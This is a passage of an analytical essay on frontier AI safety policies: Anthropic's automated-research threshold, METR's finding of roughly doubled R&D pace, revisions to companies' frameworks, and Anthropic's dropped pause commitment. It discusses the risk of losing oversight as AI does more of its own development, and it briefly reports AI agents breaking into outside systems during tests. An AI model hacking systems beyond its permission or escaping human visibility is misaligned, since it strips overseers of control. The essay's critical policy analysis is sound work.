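The example also shows why Anthropic warns against equating a doubled pace with doubled productivity. Suppose AI helps researchers find better algorithms but can't make chip factories or data centres grow faster, so computing power still only triples. To double the overall pace, algorithms would then have to supply the other 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3 = 27), which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). Researchers would probably have to become more than three times as productive to achieve that, since many of their experiments also need computing power.

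### What the edits changed

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. The higher level was already based on two years' progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the higher level required roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35) in a year. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced both levels with a single threshold for automated research.

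Anthropic has edited that threshold twice since. In April 2026 it revised the criteria for deciding whether it had crossed it. It called the April revision mostly clarification but said that the change to the criteria involved "some substantive changes" to match what it had meant all along. The changelog doesn't specify those substantive changes.

The July 2026 edit is much clearer. People at Anthropic had asked whether the company would cross the threshold if AI progress was steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Anthropic decided that it would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress used to run at 10 points a year on some index and would have fallen to 5 because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools kept it at 10. AI would have doubled the pace, but this doesn't count under the July wording because the actual pace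 must also be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, which in this example means reaching 20 points a year.

Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement. It reasons that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress will most likely continue at the same pace. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a company in that position would still depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand less and less about how its models were developed. The July wording leaves that danger to the other thresholds.

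The threshold also depends on which past period counts as the baseline. Anthropic uses the fastest pace that it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Any speed-up that it attributes to something else, such as a new training method, can therefore raise the threshold. If the pace had risen from 10 points to 13 for reasons unrelated to AI and stayed there for three generations, the threshold would move from 20 to 26. People who disagree about what caused earlier progress can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

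### February 2026: a sound conclusion on weak evidence

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, questions that were too coarse and a framing that could skew the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey was little evidence of the risk either way, partly because METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reported a METR trial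 in which programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation and had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. This turned out to be the most important criticism, because the later dispute was about partial automation.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but probably wouldn't have on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded because, after Opus 4.6 was released, METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. This is a good argument about a model that many people have used for months, but it doesn't apply to a new model that only Anthropic's staff can use. A speed-up inside one company might also produce no public reports.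 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* didn't cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, and noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### August 2026: "less than a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic no longer argued that AI was making little difference. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the new Risk Report stated that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. It also stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, though Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. A score of 62.8% on an internal test, below the 85% mark the company had set, also counted in its favor.

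According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration shown by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

METR reviewed this section too, with access to the unredacted version, and published its review on 5 November. It thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted version implied a factor of 1.97.

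That figure is less than 2, but a reader of the public report could as easily have imagined 1.3. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, so Anthropic had no real basis for saying which side of 2 it was on. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

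### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of that was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further.

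Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the list. It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and hardware use;
- training compute, staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code staff had produced and the money spent on running AI agents;
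- internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees.

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share. METR thought the two employees who worked most closely with it were the company's best-informed researchers on the subject.

The main result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quoted METR as saying that Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

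In METR's own overall judgment, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

Anthropic's public estimates had been rising towards this. It gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR arrived at a higher number because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express describes three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. If he is right, the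 models a company sells are not enough to judge whether it has crossed this threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Anthropic's threshold requires a faster pace, and it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible for it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

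Causes other than automated research can also speed up AI progress greatly. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities had started growing faster on three of the four measures it examined, and linked the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. People came up with that method, and it could have sped up progress even without AI helping with the research.

METR's estimates satisfy the policy's condition about causes, but they make the doubling itself harder to establish. Suppose Anthropic's old pace was 10 points a year, which would make the new pace 19. If AI accounts for 80% of the 9 extra points, it adds about 7, and the pace without it would be about 12. Anthropic's policy requires double the pace it would expect without AI's help, which is about 24 points. It also requires double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help, which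 is at least 20. The observed 19 falls short of both. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the pace would be 28 points and the same calculation gives a requirement of about 27, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold.

This calculation is crude, because METR's 80% is a rough estimate and causes don't always simply add up. But it suggests that, on the evidence up to October, Anthropic was close to the threshold and probably a little below it. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, going by her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Her reading is easier to defend if the word "expect" in the policy means that Anthropic can count as having crossed the threshold before the measured pace reaches it.

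Staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

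Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years before, though it said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output has more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. His assumption about the code also seems generous, since AI systems often write more lines than a person would need.

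Even a correct figure for researchers' output would need to be converted into a pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that if AI helped Anthropic as much as having its employees work four times as fast, progress might be only about 1.75 times as fast. If the same power law holds at higher speeds, doubling the pace of progress would require employees to work more than five times as fast. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even the equivalent of a fourfold employee speedup.

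People outside Anthropic report more modest gains. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, they estimated that the tools made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR had reasons to suspect that even these estimates were too high. Anthropic's employees have better models and far more computing power to run them on, so some gap is expected, but a factor of 12 isn't credible as a measure of the company's progress. The benchmark trend is much better evidence because it measures the models rather than people's impressions of their own productivity.

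The benchmark trend also has weaknesses, which METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in work that is harder to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. But the past year's average could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

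That last possibility bears on the final condition in Anthropic's policy, that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it had little confidence in its final view. Employees told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. For now, people can still see most of the work, but a company could double its pace of research without AI working alone.

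### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's conclusions did depend on the removed material.

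Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

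His argument is strong for details of training methods but weaker for the size of the acceleration, since a competitor learns little from a better estimate of how fast Anthropic is going. For now, the public has to trust METR more than METR would like. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the evidence changed their minds. Mowshowitz was surprised only that they were surprised, because he thinks the companies had been reporting much the same thing for months. He also thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

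That extrapolation goes well beyond what METR found. METR estimated a single change of pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and data like these can't show whether the pace will keep doubling or settle at its new level.

### The three filings

Anthropic was meanwhile revising its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions.

On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence stating that it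 had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. The replacement route therefore played no part in the determination. Anthropic crossed the threshold under the "expect" half of the pace route.

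Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. It explained in the filing that much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores rise after researchers have done the work to improve a model and finished training it. Suppose the pace of research doubles in January, the first model to benefit finishes training in May, and it takes two more models, at two-month intervals, to establish a trend. Anthropic would then confirm the doubling in September, after eight months of faster progress. Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration before, which suggests that this problem is real. The precautionary rule for weapons has a similar purpose to relying on expectations.

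However, this expectation is very hard to check, because Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. METR had seen forecasts of a future model's results but couldn't share them. Anthropic could fix much of this by publishing a forecast of its index score for a specific date, with a range. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the result, and competitors would learn nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

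Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "made a determination" about a named threshold in its own policy, which is much more specific than the risk warnings in a prospectus usually are. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of there, because investors may sue over one that was left out, so a vague warning that progress might accelerate would mean little. It would be odd for a company to report a determination under its own policy if its safety staff disagreed.

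### What followed from the determination

McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of progress, where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. In the filing five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the policy's threshold but did not include the analysis. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August Risk Report.

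When Anthropic first disclosed the crossing, it announced no new safeguards. In May 2025, by contrast, it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on the day it released the model. The difference is partly because the policy has no safeguards that take effect when this threshold is crossed. The planned measures are continuing projects, such as the complete logs of AI development, and Anthropic may have been well advanced with all or none of them by November.

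The logs now seem the most urgent of these projects. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work, and that these processes could become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. This is a more serious problem than speed alone, because a company that has lost track of how it builds its models may not notice that it should slow down.

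The policy also sets some requirements for "highly capable" models, defined as those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. These include outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and delaying work in two specified situations. It is unclear whether these requirements now apply, because the pace route concerns progress across many models and Anthropic hasn't attributed the crossing to a particular one. Under a strict reading of the policy, Anthropic could meet the threshold without having a highly capable model.

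One of the delay rules also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which fits a determination about future models fairly well. But the rule applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model too. The policy's table lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, with no exception for lightly redacted reports, but the table is only a summary. Anthropic could settle the question by stating whether it regards the models behind its determination as highly capable.

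In any case, Anthropic has to address the threshold in its next Risk Report, due by about the middle of February 2027. The 30-day deadline for analysing a much riskier internal model could come sooner. A determination about models that don't exist yet doesn't start the 30-day period, but a similar finding about Model 4 would.

### The same evidence under OpenAI's and Google's definitions

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High capability in AI self-improvement. It has since said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up as much. But the two companies' definitions can still be applied to what METR found.

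Anthropic's models would probably count as High under OpenAI's framework. The High threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher a good full-time engineer, which might at best double a researcher's output. If Kwa is roughly right, AI already does that much for Anthropic's researchers. Critical is a long way off, because it requires progress five times as fast for several months, and the highest figure METR mentioned was 3.

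The models would probably have reached the acceleration level in Google DeepMind's framework, because progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and that is "substantially" faster in any normal sense of the word. The models would be below the automation level, since people still direct most of the research.

The three companies would differ more in what they had to do next than in how they classified their models. Google DeepMind's rule is the most demanding because somebody would have to approve a safety case before the models did more of the research. OpenAI would need only security controls, and Anthropic mainly has to report. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI published the speed of their own progress as a single number, as METR did for Anthropic, outsiders could see whether one company had accelerated or all three.

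## Changing a threshold and judging the change

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, and four of those revisions came between April and July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rewritten their frameworks too. Some revision is unavoidable, because tests go out of date and companies learn which dangers they misjudged. But a company that can rewrite a threshold can also loosen it to allow the release of a model, and someone who reads only the new version can't tell why the threshold changed.

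### Five questions to ask about a revision

1. Did it loosen the rules or tighten them? To check, take one model and work out what the company would have had to do under each version.
2. How near was a model to the line?
3. What reason did the company give, and would it have made the same change if the change had been expensive?
4. Did outsiders get notice, and did the company point out the parts they would dislike?
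5. Did it undo a promise that other people had relied on?

Loosening a threshold a week before a release deserves much more suspicion than loosening it two years before any model could reach it, when the company has probably just learned something. The only notice Anthropic requires of itself is to publish the new version, with a record of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but outsiders have no guaranteed period in which to object.

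| Revision | Looser or tighter? | Nearest model | Reason given | Notice | Promise undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Both | None at a threshold | Fixed tests go out of date; self-copying was less dangerous than it had thought | Same day; list of changes left out a wider exception for rivals | Partly |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Both | Seven weeks before ASL-3 | Thresholds don't come in neat levels | In the changelog, but not in the website summary | Yes, to define the next level early |
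| OpenAI, April 2025 | Both | Three months before its first High model | Focus on severe, measurable harm; rivals may change the risks | Same day, with each change listed | Partly: it stopped tracking persuasion |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Looser | Eight days before ASL-3 | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Same day, described as minor | Partly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Both | Alert threshold for cyberattack already reached | Focus on the threats that need the strictest governance | Announced publicly | No clear promise |
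| Anthropic, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | One threshold already hard to rule out | Rivals, ambiguous evidence, unreachable safeguards | Same day, with long explanations | Yes, to pause |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Mostly tighter | Not stated | Lesser threats needed a formal step | Published with the new version | No |

### Anthropic's early revisions

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. From October 2024, that ability led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Its board had been expected to approve them beforehand, which was impractical because the most accurate tests kept changing.

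SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, criticised this version for replacing specific requirements with general descriptions. The criticism is fair, since anyone can check whether a model has reached a fixed score on a named test. But a fixed score can also be a poor trigger. If Anthropic had used the experts' score on the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have triggered ASL-3, although Anthropic thought that model didn't need it.

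In exchange for the flexibility, Anthropic now had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It couldn't do so for Claude Opus 4 the following May, so it activated ASL-3. This was the strictest decision Anthropic had made up to then, and it resulted from a revision that critics called vague.

The March 2025 revision is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it should have had ASL-4 tests ready when it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise seven weeks before ASL-3 took effect. It reasoned, sensibly, that a model can reach a weapons threshold long before a research one, and that thresholds don't naturally group into levels. It replaced the promise with one to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But Anthropic's website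 summary called the revision "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise but not the old one, which readers had to find in the changelog at the back of the policy.

If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would probably have had to explain in May 2025 what ASL-4 involved and whether it could reach that level. Instead, the public learned nine months later that Anthropic thought the higher levels might be impossible to reach alone.

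Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating it. The standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, it did not cover any sophisticated insiders, including an engineer stealing the model for personal gain. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This argument is plausible but incomplete, because a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

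*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a later account by Holden Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of the policy, suggests another reason. He writes that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. This differs from Anthropic's official reason for removing the requirement, which was that the protection wasn't needed. Both may be true, but a company that removes a requirement should disclose if it might otherwise have missed it.

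### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, reduced its levels to two, and added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also began requiring Safeguards Reports. OpenAI listed all of these changes, including the unpopular ones, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and so gave better notice than Anthropic had two weeks earlier.

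OpenAI's clause on rivals is also fairly strict. It applies only after another company has released such a system, whereas Anthropic's policy at the time let Anthropic act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also publicly announce the adjustment.

OpenAI's next revision has the most awkward timing of any, because the company was still deciding whether Astra was Critical when it said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI gave two explanations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*: much of the document dated from 2023, and the company was tightening its standards generally, not only because of the breach. The measures it described were stricter than before, and it told the public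 about the rewrite in advance. But when a company rewrites a rule while a model is reaching it, outsiders have to take the company's word that it would have made the same changes anyway. OpenAI could ease this worry by publishing what the old text would have required for Astra next to what the new text requires.

Google DeepMind's revisions have attracted less criticism. Its first framework set fixed intervals for testing, but the company now decides for itself whether a later version of a model is different enough to need another full assessment. Anthropic's 2024 revision similarly gave Anthropic more discretion. In September 2025 Google DeepMind narrowed its Critical Capability Levels to the most serious threats, and seven months later it added Tracked Capability Levels to cover some of what it had left out.

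One reason for the lack of protest is that Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. A company that only "aims" to do something can drop that aim without breaking its word. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because those that make strict promises are blamed for loosening them. A fairer comparison would consider both what each company's current text requires and how much that text has changed.

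### The pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, removed this commitment.

The commitment had always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how that exception grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger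 and press the US government to act. Anthropic left this change out of its list of the most notable changes in that version.

Before Version 3.0, Anthropic's policy started with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are careful too. Suppose Anthropic develops a model that can automate research and doesn't know how well a rival protects a similar model. The old policy would have required Anthropic to meet the strong standard or openly invoke the exception. The new one lets it continue, but its next Risk Report has to explain why.

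Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. In return for the change, its Risk Reports now cover some models used only inside the company, which Williams and Freund consider a real improvement. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and costs about the same, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Models were closer to the old thresholds than they had been in 2024. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the hardest thresholds within two years. Models were closer still to the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, and by 10 February Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that they had reached it. Anthropic removed that threshold two weeks later. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the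 model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had just voluntarily published a report of roughly that kind, so the main thing the public lost at the time was the obligation.

The smaller revisions since then have both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April Anthropic let the Trust demand outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction, but it also stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see the unredacted report. The minimum is now 200 employees. Anthropic said some material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The smaller readership matters because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

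### Why Anthropic gave up the commitment

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky gives a fuller argument, and competition is only part of it. The old policy implied that at the highest thresholds Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no way to do that within two years except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thinks the goal was so remote that it stopped motivating staff, who could gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came.

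He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. Being unable to show that a model is safe is very different from being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic had switched on ASL-3 because it couldn't show safety, and nine months later, after a large trial, it still couldn't convince others of the danger. He expects that a company that paused in that position would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

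His most troubling argument is that Anthropic's policy created pressure against honest assessments. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, the policy would have required a ruinous pause, which he thought would do little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

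The more burdensome the required response, the more a company wants to avoid finding that its model has crossed the threshold, which is a serious problem for any if-then commitment. The company could address this by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, rather than by making the response less burdensome. Anthropic took a small step in that direction by promising outside review in some cases, but its own executives still make the decision.

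### If every company counts only its marginal risk

The argument from competition depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models already impose. In an invented example, four companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist. With only one of these models on the market, the chance of a catastrophic attack would be 4% a year. Each additional model raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points because it gives the terrorist another set of safeguards to try to get past, so with all four available the chance is 4.6%.

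Each company can now truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. If all four reason this way, none withdraws. Withdrawing all four models would eliminate the whole 4.6% risk, but the four marginal risks add up to only 0.8 points, so no company takes responsibility for the other 3.8.

The arithmetic also supports Kaplan, because a company that withdraws alone gives up its place at the frontier and reduces the danger only from 4.6% to 4.4%. The argument from competition is therefore correct about what each company can do alone, but it would be disastrous if every company followed it.

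It works much less well for the company that reaches a threshold first. In the example, the first model adds the full 4 points. Even if a rival would have released an equivalent six months later, the first company has added half a year of a 4% annual risk, or about 2 points, ten times what a fourth company adds. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, without the numbers. The old exception applied once another developer had reached a threshold or was about to. He reads the new policy as letting Anthropic reach one first, even when the extra danger isn't small.

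Anthropic makes two promises that partly address this. The first is to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small, which would reveal the 3.8 points that nobody counts. The second, in an appendix on competitors, is to delay a model that can automate research if no rival will soon have one. But if six months counts as "soon", the second promise doesn't cover a company that is six months ahead of its rivals.

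The appendix also puts the burden of proof in an odd place. For weapons, Anthropic applies safeguards when it can't rule out that a model is dangerous. But it has to delay only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, so uncertainty excuses it from acting, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. Karnofsky defends this by arguing that a pledge to pause without good evidence about rivals could force the company to take a very costly step that nobody thinks is wise. He expects the appendix to do little good or harm as it stands, and regards it mainly as a statement of intentions.

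He and Anthropic disagree on a more basic point. The policy calls the race a collective action problem, meaning the companies would be better off if they all held back, but each gains by going ahead alone. If so, the natural solution is promises of the form "we will if you will", and Anthropic should make them as strong and easy to verify as it can. Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't see the race that way. He thought some companies close behind the leaders would treat any slowdown as an opportunity, and that a voluntary industry-wide pause wasn't plausible.

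### The pauses of 2026

Events since then have given Anthropic's description more support. After AI agents broke into outside systems during tests, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies within hours. Signing a letter commits a company to little, and the companies furthest from the frontier have the least reason to sign, but the endorsements suggest that at least two leading developers would accept a joint slowdown.

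Companies also paused training on their own, which many people had thought they wouldn't do. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that summer, and Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computers that protect the weights better. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

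None of this put the companies out of business. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn and raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. So a company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but this is little evidence about whether it could withstand the pause of a year or more that the old policy might have required, which is the kind Karnofsky argued against.

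The summer pauses also followed publicly visible break-ins, while Karnofsky's doubt was about a company pausing over a danger it couldn't demonstrate. The November delay is a slightly better test of that doubt, because Amodei called it proactive and not a response to any particular risk, but six weeks is too short to show how rivals would respond to a long delay.

Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a partial counterexample, since some of the work it stopped was stopped because of a finding under its framework, though it is debatable whether a slowdown of a few weeks is significant.

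Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A developer that pauses when it seems wise, without having promised to, can't reassure a rival beforehand, so it does nothing to persuade the rival to hold back as well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He does want a slowdown, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. He argues that a responsible company can lead others to act more responsibly, because they copy the practices that attract recruits and customers. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

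He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The old pledge was similar in spirit, but it required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were good enough. Under Amodei's version, Anthropic would stop only if its leaders concluded that building AI safely was impossible, and he doesn't say what evidence would persuade them.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

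Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. He also thanks Anthropic for admitting this before it had to, and doesn't think it should have paused just because an old document said so. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but said that people should still hold a company to account for breaking its promises.

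The strongest critics mostly agree with Anthropic about what it should have done in February. Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but came to accept the decision. They describe three options: Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They say using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment the company wouldn't follow, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

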